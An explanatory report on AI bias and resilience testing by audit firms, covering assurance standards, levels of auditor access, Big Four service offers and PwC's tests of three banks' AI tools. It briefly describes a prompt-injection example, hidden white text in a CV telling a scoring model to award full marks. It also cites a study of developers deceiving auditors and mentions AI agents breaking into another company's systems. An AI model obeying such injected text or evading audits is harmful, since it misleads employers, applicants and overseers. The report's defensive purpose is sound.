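# Bias and Resilience Testing of AI Systems by Audit Firms

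## What auditors mean by testing, assurance and a system

Accountancy firms, consultancies and specialist assessors sell bias and resilience testing to companies that build or use AI. A bias test checks for systematic differences in how a system treats groups of people, such as a recruitment tool that scores women's applications lower than men's. A resilience test checks what goes wrong when the system's inputs or surroundings change. Some clients want the results for their own engineers, while others want an outsider's signed conclusion to show to customers, regulators or investors. Stricter rules apply to work that leads to a signed conclusion.

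AI assurance is a young trade. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British market at more than 524 companies and about £1 billion of value added in 2024, but says the quality of what they sell is unclear. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Policy texts use "audit", "assurance", "certification" and "verification" more or less interchangeably, according to *AI assessments* (2025), which the accountancy firm EY wrote with two professional bodies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" only for work on a system's outcomes and "assurance" for work that also covers the process behind them. To accountants, assurance means that an independent practitioner has gathered evidence and issued a formal conclusion against stated criteria. The word is regulated in some places, which is why the software company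 Caseware calls its product an "evaluation report", as its executive Danielle Supkis Cheek explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*.

### Tests of controls and substantive testing

Take a company that reports $50 million of sales. An auditor who doubts the figure can pull a sample of invoices and trace each one to a delivery note and a bank receipt. That is substantive testing: the auditor tests the thing itself. The auditor can also examine a safeguard that the company relies on, say a manager who must approve every large invoice, and find out whether the manager really does. That is a test of controls. The rules for auditors of US listed companies, in the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, sort an auditor's detailed responses to the risk of error into these two categories. (The PCAOB is the US regulator of those auditors.)

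A test of controls covers both design and operation. The auditor checks whether the control would catch errors if people followed it, and whether a competent person with the right authority followed it for the whole period. In the PCAOB's ranking, asking staff provides the weakest evidence and is never enough on its own. Watching staff, inspecting documents, and redoing the control provide progressively stronger evidence.

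Suppose a bank runs a customer chatbot, and its policy requires a compliance officer to read a sample of conversations every month and report the bad ones. To test that control, an auditor would interview the officer, inspect the monthly reports and perhaps re-mark one month's sample to see whether the officer had caught the errors. To test the chatbot substantively, the auditor would ask it 500 questions and mark the answers. If 25 are wrong, the error rate in the sample is 5 per cent and, allowing for sampling error, the true rate is likely to be between about 3 and 7 per cent. If none is wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 600 wrong answers a month if the chatbot gives 100,000. Both estimates hold only if the 500 questions resemble those that customers ask.

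Tests of controls and substantive tests cannot replace each other. A company may hold its monthly reviews on schedule, with every signature in order, and still record the same high error rate each time. Conversely, the PCAOB forbids auditors to infer that a control works merely because substantive tests found no errors.

Financial auditors must perform substantive tests for any significant risk they identify, even if the controls look good. But the PCAOB warns that it may be impossible to design substantive tests that are sufficient on their own when information exists only in electronic form or comes from a complex model. A bank's chatbot fits this description fairly well. Customers can type anything and the supplier may change the model, so 500 answers collected in March are weak evidence of how the chatbot will answer in October. Someone also has to check whether the bank would notice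 if the answers changed.

Auditors of algorithms use their own terms for a similar distinction. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience of bias audits in New York, distinguishes direct assessment, where the auditor runs the procedures, from indirect verification, where the client runs them and the auditor judges the evidence. Direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping, while indirect verification is cheaper for a large client with its own audit team. These terms match the distinction in financial audit only loosely, because the client's evidence may include the results of its own 500 questions, and an auditor who reads that spreadsheet learns something about the chatbot second-hand.

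Kim and colleagues examine both process and outcomes because they regard each as an incomplete signal of quality. They rely on the widely held premise that good process shapes later behaviour, but acknowledge that testing it rigorously would take long studies across many fields.

### What the firm signs

The main international standard for this kind of work is the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The IAASB, a board that writes standards for auditors worldwide, designed it for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. A practitioner gathers evidence and expresses a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of "intended users", people other than the party responsible for the subject matter. The conclusion is about a stated subject measured against stated criteria. A practitioner therefore could not conclude that "the chatbot is fair" without criteria for fairness,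 but might be able to conclude that "the chatbot's error rate differs by no more than two percentage points between English and Polish speakers".

Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can provide two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports whether they found anything to suggest a material misstatement. According to *What can non-audit assurance do for your business?*, by the accountancy firm AAB, a reasonable assurance conclusion usually opens with "In our opinion" and a limited one with "Nothing has come to our attention". ISAE 3000 expressly excludes agreed-upon procedures and consulting.

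In the United States, accountants follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of CPAs, which call reasonable assurance an "examination" and limited assurance a "review". The Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) explains the choices with an invented day-care centre that advertises more staff per child than the law requires. Parents and regulators ask for proof, and the centre's managers would like an accountant's opinion. But the managers lack a reasonable basis for asserting that they comply, so they cannot have an assertion-based examination or a review. They settle for agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant carries out listed steps and reports the findings without giving an opinion. A company that cannot explain how it knows its chatbot is unbiased would face the same obstacle, because the accountant's work cannot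 replace the company's own work.

| Form of work | What the reader gets | Who may rely on it | Rules behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance (US: examination) | A positive opinion | Intended users, including outsiders | ISAE 3000; AT-C 205 |
| Limited assurance (US: review) | A statement on whether anything adverse came to light | Intended users, including outsiders | ISAE 3000; AT-C 210 |
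| Agreed-upon procedures | Steps and findings, no opinion | Named parties, or general readers if the report carries no restriction | ISRS 4400; AT-C 215 |
| Certification | A certificate of conformity with a published standard | Anyone relying on the certificate, within its scope | The standard and the scheme's rules |
| Advisory testing | Findings and advice | The client | The contract |

Who may rely on an agreed-upon procedures report depends on which standards apply. The American Institute's standards allow the report to be open to all readers, but the PCAOB's *AT Section 201* requires the accountant to restrict it to the parties who agreed to the procedures.

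The American Institute is also revising its standards. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) describes the drafts, which were open for comment until 30 June 2026. An accountant performing a review under these drafts would not have to obtain evidence that the client's information is accurate and complete. For an AI system, that information might be the conversation log, so the accountant could reach a limited-assurance conclusion using a log that no outsider has checked for gaps.

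Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI) distinguishes testing, which covers products, from certification, which covers organisations, in *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), a conference report from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). In accreditation, a national body checks the certifier. The best-known AI certification is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to manage AI.

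The level of assurance and the thing tested are separate but easily confused. Esther Mallowah, the ICAEW's head of tech policy, says in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* that ISAE 3000 can apply to AI, though she sees room for debate. EY gives the example of an ISAE 3000 engagement on whether a company's AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. A firm could give reasonable assurance (the higher of the two levels) on this without asking a chatbot any questions.

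### Components and the whole system

A hiring assistant might have five components. A data feed collects applications from a jobs website and converts the CVs to plain text. A model scores each application from 0 to 100. A filter removes applicants who miss a fixed requirement. A ranking rule shortlists the top fifth of the remaining applicants. A human reviewer reads the shortlist and decides whom to interview. The whole system includes these five components as the employer uses them, and the people, data and procedures around them, such as the wording of the advertisement, the recruiters' instructions and the route for complaints.

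Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and the model scores both groups identically. The filter rejects anyone with a career break of more than a year, which removes 50 men and 150 women. The ranking rule then shortlists a fifth of the rest, 90 men and 70 women. A bias test of the model would find no difference between the groups, but a test of the shortlist would find that 18 per cent of the men and 14 per cent of the women got through. The human reviewer might narrow or widen that gap, so an auditor would need to test the final invitations to measure the difference in outcomes.

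*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about resilience: failures can come from interactions among components, which makes it hard to know whether testing the model is enough. A system can fail even if each of its components passes its own tests.

### Bias and resilience

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or performs for them. Treatment and performance can come apart. The hiring assistant may shortlist men and women at equal rates and still misjudge women's applications more often. A common measure of unequal treatment is the demographic parity gap, the absolute difference between two groups' average outcomes:

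gap = |average outcome for group A − average outcome for group B|

For the shortlist above, that is |18 − 14|, or 4 percentage points. New York's hiring law instead uses a ratio of such rates, called the impact ratio. Owotogbe and colleagues define fairness as the avoidance of *unjustified* differences, and counting cannot show whether the employer's rule on career breaks is justified.

Resilience is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs, conditions or attackers change. Researchers mostly say "robustness", as does the EU's AI Act, while the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST lists "resilience" among the marks of trustworthy AI. The two words are near-synonyms in most audit work. A tester of the hiring assistant might try five kinds of change:

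- Repeated runs. The tester submits one CV twenty times and compares the scores. Nothing in the input changes, but many language models choose their words partly at random. Without this baseline, nobody can tell whether a different score in a later test came from the change or from chance.
- Reworded inputs. The CV describes the same career in other words, or with typing errors. If the tester alters only the name, from a man's to a woman's, the same technique becomes a bias test.
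- Unusual cases, such as a CV with no dates or with a qualification from a country that rarely appears in the data.
- Shifted data. The employer built the assistant on applications for office jobs and now uses it for warehouse work.
- Deliberate attack. An applicant hides white text on a white page that instructs the model to award full marks. Testers who try such things on purpose call it red teaming.

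Passing on one item is weak evidence of passing on the others. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore expect a robustness claim to name the object under test, the acceptable behaviour with its pass mark, and the condition under which that behaviour must hold. For example, "The model's score moves by no more than five points when a CV contains up to ten typing errors" meets this standard, although it does not cover attacks, while "The model is robust" names only the object.

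### Levels of access

The tests an auditor can run depend on the access the client provides. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary user could. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate results of each computation). Documentary access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "outside-the-box" access, covers material such as training data, source code, logs and internal documents. Tests of controls rely largely on documents and interviews, while substantive testing needs at least black-box access.

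Writers define grey-box access, the intermediate level, differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats it as a degree of access to the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the access a deployer has, which includes logs, the standing instructions given to the model and the documents it looks up, but not the weights. The second definition fits many audit clients. For example, a bank that rents its chatbot's model from a supplier cannot give auditors white-box access because the bank doesn't have it.

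In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the model, number of queries and size. When these auditors estimated the demographic parity gap across 1,650 small classifiers, more queries and a larger auditor mattered more than access to the model's internals. A second experiment simulated a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. Access to the internals was decisive for catching this. The classifiers in both experiments were far simpler than a commercial hiring tool, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures. It suggests that a black-box bias test can do well as long as the auditor has plenty of data and the client answers its queries honestly.

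Clients often refuse to give auditors access. The UK government reports that assurance firms see lack of information as a barrier, which it attributes to commercial confidentiality, other priorities and fear of oversharing. Access can also be limited in ways that the terms "black-box" and "white-box" don't describe. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days in OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers had seven pre-agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved.

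### The firms

The Big Four accountancies (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are one of four kinds of firm that sell this work, and they bring the assurance standards and a long client list. Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner, told the ICAEW conference that AI assurance helps answer whether a system operates as intended, whether its data represent the people it serves, whether the controls around it are well designed and whether its documentation is accurate. Some of these questions are substantive and others are about controls, so a buyer needs to know which ones a given engagement will answer.

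Accredited security assessors come from information security. They certify companies against ISO 27001 or, if they employ licensed accountants, issue SOC 2 reports on a service company's controls. The AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, takes a similar approach to ISO 27001, so these assessors could move into AI work easily.

Small specialist firms that audit algorithms grew out of research on bias and accountability. Holistic AI, whose founders began at University College London, divides its assessments into three layers, which cover technical matters, controls and documentation, and the client's appetite for risk. Specialist AI testing companies concentrate on the technical part and sell test software, test questions and red-teaming, usually as advisory work.

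The categories overlap. BSI, for example, certifies management systems and also sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets directly. A more lasting difference is in the professional obligations of whoever signs the report or certificate. A practitioner who claims to follow ISAE 3000 must comply with the accountants' international code of ethics and belong to a firm with a system of quality control, or meet requirements at least as demanding. No established AI assurance profession yet holds the other firms to a shared code. In September 2025 the UK government announced a consortium to develop a voluntary code.

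## What firms and auditors say they do

Most of what outsiders know about the Big Four's AI work comes from press releases, service pages and interviews. These show what a firm is willing to sell and how it describes the work, but not how well its staff do it. Firms also have a commercial reason to make their services sound broad, so their statements are most credible when they limit what the firm claims to do.

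The firms' public offers stood roughly as follows in late 2026.

| Firm | Formal assurance on offer | Standard or framework named | Testing of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Assurance over AI controls (UK); "AI Risk Report" (US); certification (Canada) | IAASB standards; American Institute standards; ISO/IEC 42001 | Accuracy, fairness and robustness, sold as advice in the UK |
| Deloitte | Reports on controls; certifications | SOC | Model validation, listed with governance work |
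| EY | Not specified | None | Assessments of model performance |
| KPMG | Attestation against existing frameworks | SOC and several security frameworks | Statistical tests and model validation, listed apart from attestation |

### PwC

The clearest statement came from PwC UK (2025), which launched a set of services called "Assurance for AI" on 22 July 2025 and said explicitly that its two parts are distinct. The new part is formal, independent assurance over "relevant AI controls", under standards such as the IAASB's. The other part is advisory work that PwC had sold for years, and the firm lists tests of accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness there.

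For the bank with the customer chatbot, PwC could give a formal conclusion that the compliance officer's monthly review was well designed and had run all year. If the bank wanted PwC to ask the chatbot 500 questions and count the wrong answers, it would be buying advice, not assurance. The assurance team might still ask the chatbot some questions to see whether the officer had missed any errors, but its conclusion would be about the officer's review. PwC's assurance on a bank's AI therefore does not necessarily mean that PwC has vouched for the AI's answers.

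PwC's firms in other countries distinguish less clearly between assurance and related services. The US firm, PwC (2025), had launched a service of the same name seven weeks earlier. It promised clients an "independent perspective" on the integrity, robustness and fairness of their systems. It described the service as independent assurance "and other related services", but did not say which of these included the fairness work. PwC Australia (2025) published an almost identical list, and its assurance leader, Sue Horlin, spoke of providing "independent assessments and opinions". A formal opinion on fairness would go well beyond the British offer, but PwC Australia names no standard for one, and Horlin may have meant opinions on controls.

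By November 2026 the US firm had a more specific product, which PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* describes as an "AI Risk Report" prepared under the American Institute's standards. PwC doesn't say whether a client would get an examination, a review or agreed-upon procedures. The criteria cover governance, risk management, security, privacy and the way the client develops and deploys its models. PwC mentions bias only in a list of questions for clients to ask themselves. It promises evidence that AI systems are managed to produce "consistent, reliable outcomes", which sounds like a claim about outputs, although an auditor might support it largely by testing controls.

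PwC Canada (2026) began offering certification against ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2026. This belongs with the work on controls.

### Deloitte

Deloitte (2026) announced in August that its US firm had expanded its "AI Controls and Assurance" services, which combine advice and assurance. Clients can hire Deloitte to set up AI governance, assess risks, validate models, redesign controls or modernise their internal audit. For outside readers, Deloitte mentions certifications and SOC reports, which cover controls.

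Of the services Deloitte lists in its announcement, model validation is the most likely to involve testing outputs directly, and Deloitte groups it with governance work. The announcement does not mention bias or fairness. Frank Milano, who leads Deloitte's US assurance business, says the firm assesses what a client's AI "actually does", but none of the listed services commits Deloitte to a signed conclusion about that.

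The breadth of the offer also creates an independence problem. If Deloitte redesigns how a bank reviews its chatbot and then reports on whether the review works, it is assessing its own work. Deloitte does not explain in the announcement how it would keep the two kinds of work apart.

### EY

EY's (2026) main announcement of the year, made on 7 April, is mostly about its own use of AI. The firm is giving software agents to 130,000 staff who carry out financial audits and other assurance work. This differs from auditing a client's AI, though firms often announce the two together. EY also mentions new client services covering "AI diagnostics, governance, risk management, and controls", but it names no standard for them and does not mention tests for bias or robustness. It acknowledges that the complexities of providing assurance on AI are "still emerging".

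A page from EY's US firm describes evaluating data sources, assessing model performance regularly and monitoring for drift, a decline in performance as the data change. EY expects assurance staff to bring skills in process documentation, internal control testing and evidence-based verification. It also proposes a formal attestation that traces data through a company's systems. For a hiring assistant, such an attestation could establish that every CV reached the model complete and unaltered, but not that the model scored the CVs fairly.

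### KPMG

KPMG is the most explicit of the four firms about hands-on testing. *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) describes services the US firm announced in September 2025. One combines risk assessments and control testing with direct statistical tests of AI systems. Another validates models' accuracy, assumptions and regulatory compliance, and a third assesses whether AI-related changes affect a client's controls over financial reporting.

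KPMG separately lists "formal, independent assurance", which it offers against existing frameworks including SOC, FedRAMP (for cloud services that US government agencies use), SWIFT (for banks on the international payments network) and HITRUST (which began in healthcare). These frameworks are mostly about security, so an AI system could satisfy all of them without anyone measuring whether it treats men and women alike. KPMG says its list is not complete, so it may also accept criteria that cover fairness, but it names none.

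KPMG's *What does it mean to "assure AI" in finance?* (May 2026) argues that assurance must expand "from outcomes to systems", meaning from a company's financial statements to the data, models and controls that help to produce them. KPMG presents this as something auditors will need to do in the future.

KPMG's other national firms use the same terms for different services. KPMG Australia's *AI Assurance* service page lists help with an AI strategy and a business case alongside "AI model control testing", but no formal opinion. TechNode Global reports that KPMG has introduced a framework in Singapore for assessing governance, regulatory compliance, reliability and security. A buyer who asks KPMG for "AI assurance" could get anything from a consultant's workshop to an attestation report, depending on the country and the contract.

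KPMG (2026) sells a security review of AI systems in which staff read the application's code line by line, but it warns that its services may not be permissible for companies whose accounts it audits. Independence rules may therefore prevent a company's financial auditor, which already knows its controls well, from doing some of the testing. KPMG also sought outside proof that one of its own AI agents was reliable, and KPMG (2026) reports that the agent went through more than 900 tests for a certificate from a specialist company.

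### Why the firms hold back from an opinion on a model

None of the four firms names a client in its announcements that has received a formal opinion on an AI system, and no such opinion from a Big Four firm appears to be public. Some may exist in private, since companies usually show SOC 2 reports only to customers who ask for them and may do the same with reports on AI.

A lack of standards does not fully explain the absence, because German accountants have had criteria for auditing a whole AI system for more than three years. Germany's institute of public auditors, the IDW, issued IDW PS 861, a standard for audits of AI systems, in March 2023. Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* explains that the standard builds on ISAE 3000 and covers ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance. The auditor concentrates on the company's own description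 of its system and the explanation that its legal representatives provide.

*Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reported in the Financial Times in June 2025 that Deloitte, EY and PwC were all preparing to launch AI assurance. But Pragasen Morgan, an EY partner and the firm's UK technology risk leader, said EY was "still quite a way away" from unequivocally giving assurance on an AI model, and did not think any other Big Four firm was ready to give complete assurance either. Models keep taking in data and developing, Morgan said, so they won't always react the same way in a given scenario. An audit firm could also face large liabilities if a product it had assured did not work as expected.

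Changes to the model make assurance harder but do not rule it out. Companies change too, so financial auditors give an opinion on the accounts for a stated period. A practitioner could likewise name the version of the chatbot and the dates of the tests, and could measure random variation by asking each question several times. But the opinion might be out of date as soon as the supplier updated the model, and customers might not know. Morgan was also ruling out a level of assurance that the standards do not require, since even reasonable assurance is never "complete".

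Liability is a harder problem to solve. Outsiders who rely on a formal conclusion and lose money may try to recover it from the firm that signed. Audit firms know from long experience what goes wrong in company accounts and what the claims cost, but they have no comparable record for AI hiring assistants or chatbots. Advisory findings are safer because they go to one client under a contract that can cap the damages. A conclusion on controls is also safer, because the firm vouches for a control such as a monthly review and not for the system's answers. This may be why PwC UK confined its formal offer to controls, although PwC does not give that reason.

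Lack of testing skill does not seem to be the obstacle. Marc Bena, chief technology officer for audit at PwC UK, told Kissin that the firm already checked whether clients' chatbots answered accurately and looked for problems such as bias. PwC has also published tests of three banks' AI tools. Its staff were testing outputs before the July launch, but PwC kept that work on the advisory side. Deloitte, EY and KPMG did not commit to a formal conclusion on a model's fairness or robustness in their 2026 announcements either.

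### Smaller firms

Smaller accountancy firms report test results to outsiders without giving an opinion. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* advertises agreed-upon procedures reports to AI companies and promises that they shorten sales cycles and lower legal liability. In such a report on the bank's chatbot, the accountant might state that 25 of 500 agreed questions got answers that did not match the answer key. The reader would have to decide whether 5 per cent was acceptable and whether the questions were any good. Sensiba's page is marketing and does not establish that buyers find the reports useful. But the reports combine substantive testing with an accountant's signature, which the Big Four's formal offers mostly do not.

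In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, the specialist algorithm auditor BABL AI complains that vendors call their systems "fair" or "safe" while the field has no consistent way for an independent party to check the claim and issue a defensible opinion. It proposes ISAE 3000 as the base for AI assurance, though it admits that the standard is an imperfect match and needs more work. Content such as agreed criteria for fairness is still missing.

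Clients seldom describe this work in public, but Rachel Kirkham, chief technology officer of MindBridge, which sells AI tools to auditors, does so in ICAEW's *How assurance helps to support AI adoption*. She says that the specialist firm Holistic AI assesses the company's algorithms every year for privacy, explainability, robustness, resilience and bias. The list gives no explanation of how robustness differs from resilience. MindBridge commissioned the work partly because some of its own clients lacked the experience to understand what its tools were doing. It now goes through the same process when it builds new models. Kirkham's account shows that one buyer values repeated assessment enough to pay for it, but it includes no test results, so readers can't tell how demanding the assessments are.

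### The British market

In September 2025, the UK government described an AI assurance market with an estimated 12,500 staff. Its figures show that independent third parties make up a relatively small share of that market, so these firms may be only a small part of it. Kissin reports that AI developers supply most of the assurance, which raises concerns about independence. Some of what developers and others sell is light-touch advice or a check against a single piece of legislation.

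Buyers have few ways to tell good work from bad. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but the roadmap says none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The technical standards that buyers might use to compare firms' work are still developing. In its algorithm-testing service, BSI uses an existing one, ISO/IEC 24027, to standardise how it measures bias.

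Skills are also in short supply. Research for the government by the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train their AI auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, one practitioner says she keeps up by following software suppliers on LinkedIn and going to their product demonstrations. "There's no university course for this," she says. An auditor who learns mainly from the companies that sell the tools may find it harder to notice what the tools miss.

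The government considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. It judged the first the most promising in the near term. It warned that certifying a process such as a bias audit might suggest that experts agree on best practice when they do not. To improve access to information, it pointed to secure computing environments in which an auditor can examine a system without exposing its secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted such an environment.

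Progress since then has been mostly organisational. The promised consortium started work in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, build a skills framework and map the information that assurance providers need from clients. This work could lead to a professional certificate, probably for AI auditors first. techUK's *One year on* reports that all three tasks are under way, and that the National Physical Laboratory now leads a Centre for AI Measurement to meet the aims of the government's £11 million innovation fund for AI assurance. techUK is the technology industry's trade association and a partner in the consortium, so it has an interest in sounding optimistic. Even so, it wrote in June that demand for assurance exists but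 the profession to deliver it credibly "does not yet".

Forecasts of the market's growth deserve little weight. An earlier UK government study put its potential at more than £6.53 billion by 2035, and the 2025 roadmap put it at £18.8 billion. Both figures depend on the obstacles to growth going away. The earlier study had already identified most of them, including buyers who do not understand the risks or the value of assurance and limited access to information about new models.

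*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines how the field might become a profession. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, market incentives could replace formal regulation only if organisations create shared definitions and practices. The Big Four's service pages suggest this is far off, since even national branches of the same firm use "AI assurance" in different senses.

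### Surveys and trials

Researchers were studying algorithmic auditing before the Big Four launched these services. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, scanned the field, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* cites it. Other researchers have since interviewed auditors who work under New York's hiring law.

In the largest recent survey, Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for a method of auditing robustness. The researchers had screened 2,890 records and drawn the requirements from the 74 studies they kept. The requirements cover matters such as which robustness claim the audit tests, which parts of the system it covers, what evidence it needs and when it must be repeated. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2 per cent were "agree" or "strongly agree". The researchers classified 41 of the requirements as strongly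 supported and the other two as supported.

These figures measure whether practitioners approve of the requirements. A practitioner can agree that an audit should state its scope and still sign reports that leave it vague, and few professionals would disagree with a rule that sounds sensible. The survey therefore does not show how many audits meet the requirements, or whether those that do catch more faults. Owotogbe and colleagues say that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real robustness audits. They also acknowledge that their literature search may have missed relevant work, because they kept out irrelevant papers by searching only for studies that mentioned practitioners and interviews or surveys.

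The practitioners' 586 written comments are in some ways more informative than the ratings, because practitioners could use them to raise issues that the literature had missed. In response to the comments, the researchers added a 44th requirement, on external components and supply-chain dependencies. This requirement matters for the bank that rents its chatbot's model, but no one has rated it because it came out of the survey.

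Kim and colleagues tried their method on two working systems: a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. In their method, an assessor first establishes who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring. The assessor then interviews those people and examines material such as data, models and experimental results. Finally, the assessor uses a scoring grid to compare the system with best practice and recommends improvements in a report.

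Kim and colleagues report that the method found problems specific to each system and was usable in two very different organisations. This is better evidence than a survey of opinions, but it is still thin. The researchers ran both trials of their own method, and the six experts judged how usable and effective it seemed rather than using it on a system themselves. No second team assessed the same housing tool to see whether it would reach the same findings. Kim and colleagues call the results early and say that larger and longer studies are needed. The trials also showed that timing matters and that assessors need room to adapt the method to each organisation, which will make it harder to compare different firms' reports.

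## PwC's published tests of three banks' AI tools

PwC has published accounts of its tests on AI tools at Standard Chartered, the Singaporean bank UOB and Virgin Money. These accounts are the most detailed public record of a Big Four firm testing an AI system's outputs directly. The Standard Chartered and UOB tests were part of a 2025 pilot in Singapore that paired companies with outside testers. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), the non-profit that ran the pilot, published a case report on each. The sources for the Virgin Money test are PwC's marketing pages, a filmed interview and the abstract of a paper by staff of both companies.

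The accounts describe the methods well but give almost no results, and only the Virgin Money test comes with figures. Standard Chartered's findings are confidential, UOB's case report contains none, and the pilot's organisers did not ask any participant for test results. PwC's *Building trust in AI* (2025) mentions "findings published in a report" on Standard Chartered, but that report covers the method and the lessons learnt, not how well the tool performed.

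| | Standard Chartered | UOB | Virgin Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Drafts emails to wealth-management clients | Answers staff questions about company documents | General assistant for staff |
| Test material | 20 invented client profiles with two drafts each, then more samples and edge cases | Questions on 10 public documents | 1,464 outputs |
| Qualities tested | Accuracy, robustness, completeness, coherence, engagement, internal compliance | Accuracy, robustness, completeness | Nine, including accuracy, robustness, bias and toxicity |
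| Bias | Outside the two priority areas | Considered but not tested | Tested, no figures published |
| PwC's time | About 520 hours | About 520 hours | Four to five weeks, hours not published |
| Bank's time | About 100 hours | About 80 hours | Not published |
| Published results | None | None | Accuracy rose from 40% to 85% with better prompting |

### The tools and the test material

Standard Chartered's tool drafts client emails for relationship managers to review. A language model writes each draft from data on the client, the client's investment preferences, the recommendations of a separate algorithm and the market views of the bank's chief investment office. The tool was still in a pilot phase, according to the AI Verify Foundation's case report, so PwC could test only the features that already worked.

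The bank gave PwC 20 invented client profiles and two drafts that the tool had written for each. Forty drafts cover few situations, so the two teams created more profiles. Some were edge cases, meaning unusual but plausible clients, which might include someone with all their savings in cash. The teams have not published the final number of profiles. The bank's market views stayed the same throughout, so the test could not show how the drafts would change if those views changed.

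Standard Chartered staff ran the tool and sent PwC the draft emails, so PwC did not see the tool produce them. Nothing suggests that the bank picked flattering examples, but PwC would have found it hard to tell if it had. PwC did have unusually good access in another respect, because it could read the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what an email must contain, how to arrange it and what to leave out.

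UOB's chatbot was already live for selected staff. A user gives a technical team a company's public report, such as its financial statements, and the team checks and uploads it. The user then chooses a question from a library of prompts. The chatbot finds relevant passages in the report, and Meta's Llama 3.1 language model writes an answer from them. The user reviews and amends the answer before the bank uses it.

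UOB kept its real prompts and its experts' validated answers confidential, so PwC's staff arbitrarily chose ten companies, wrote questions similar to the bank's and worked out the correct answers from public documents. The bank then reviewed those answers. UOB was also worried about slowing down other applications on the same infrastructure, so the testers used a sandbox, a copy of the chatbot kept apart from live work. Someone pasted in each question and recorded each answer by hand. The AI Verify Foundation's case report on UOB describes the results as only a proxy for the deployed chatbot's performance.

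Virgin Money's assistant, which PwC does not name, drafts content, summarises documents and email threads, and answers questions about documents. Most banks skipped validating such tools by classifying them as productivity tools rather than models, according to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026). Virgin Money validated its assistant before rolling it out to all staff. Gonis, Kalantzaki, Nowicka and colleagues say in *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* that they designed the validation method to comply with SS1/23, the UK's rules on how banks manage model risk. They used language models to generate test data and to mark the outputs.

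### How PwC builds an LLM judge

In all three tests, PwC combined human experts, statistical measures and an LLM judge. *Keeping Models Safe* (Kalantzaki, 2025), a set of slides on validation at Virgin Money, compares the three methods. The right experts give the best judgements, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent. Statistical measures are reproducible and easy to scale, but they handle nuance poorly and may understate accuracy. An LLM judge handles ambiguous language better, but it is not always accurate or reproducible, and its choice between two answers can depend on the order in which they are presented.

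The argument for using one language model to mark another's answers is that marking is easier than writing. PwC's *Testing the untestable* calls this an empirical observation. The argument is most convincing when the marking model has information that the tested system lacked, such as the correct answer.

The Standard Chartered test shows how PwC builds a judge for a particular client:

1. PwC's staff go through the system prompt and extract a list of requirements. They sort these under four headings: completeness, coherence, engagement and internal compliance.
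2. They turn the requirements into instructions for the judge. One of the bank's concerns was promissory language, so the judge might have to decide whether a draft promises the client a return. The instructions can include the correct answer or examples of acceptable text.
3. The judge reads each draft and decides which requirements it meets. The score is the percentage met.
4. Human experts score some of the same drafts on the same measures, and PwC compares their scores with the judge's.

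The second step took substantial effort. Leigh Bates, the PwC partner who leads its work on AI risk, writes in the pilot report that more complex assessments need more elaborate prompts, which take some trial and error to get right. The reasons for a judge's verdict are also hard to see. Bates adds that a judge may be biased when it comes from the same family of models as the system it marks. He says PwC had not observed this in its own assessments, but he gives no data.

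The percentage of requirements met can mislead because it counts every requirement equally. If there are 20 requirements, a draft that uses the wrong greeting and runs too long meets 18 of them and scores 90 per cent. So does a draft that guarantees a 10 per cent return and mentions a restricted investment, though that draft could get the bank into serious trouble. A reader would need the results for each requirement, or at least for the most important ones.

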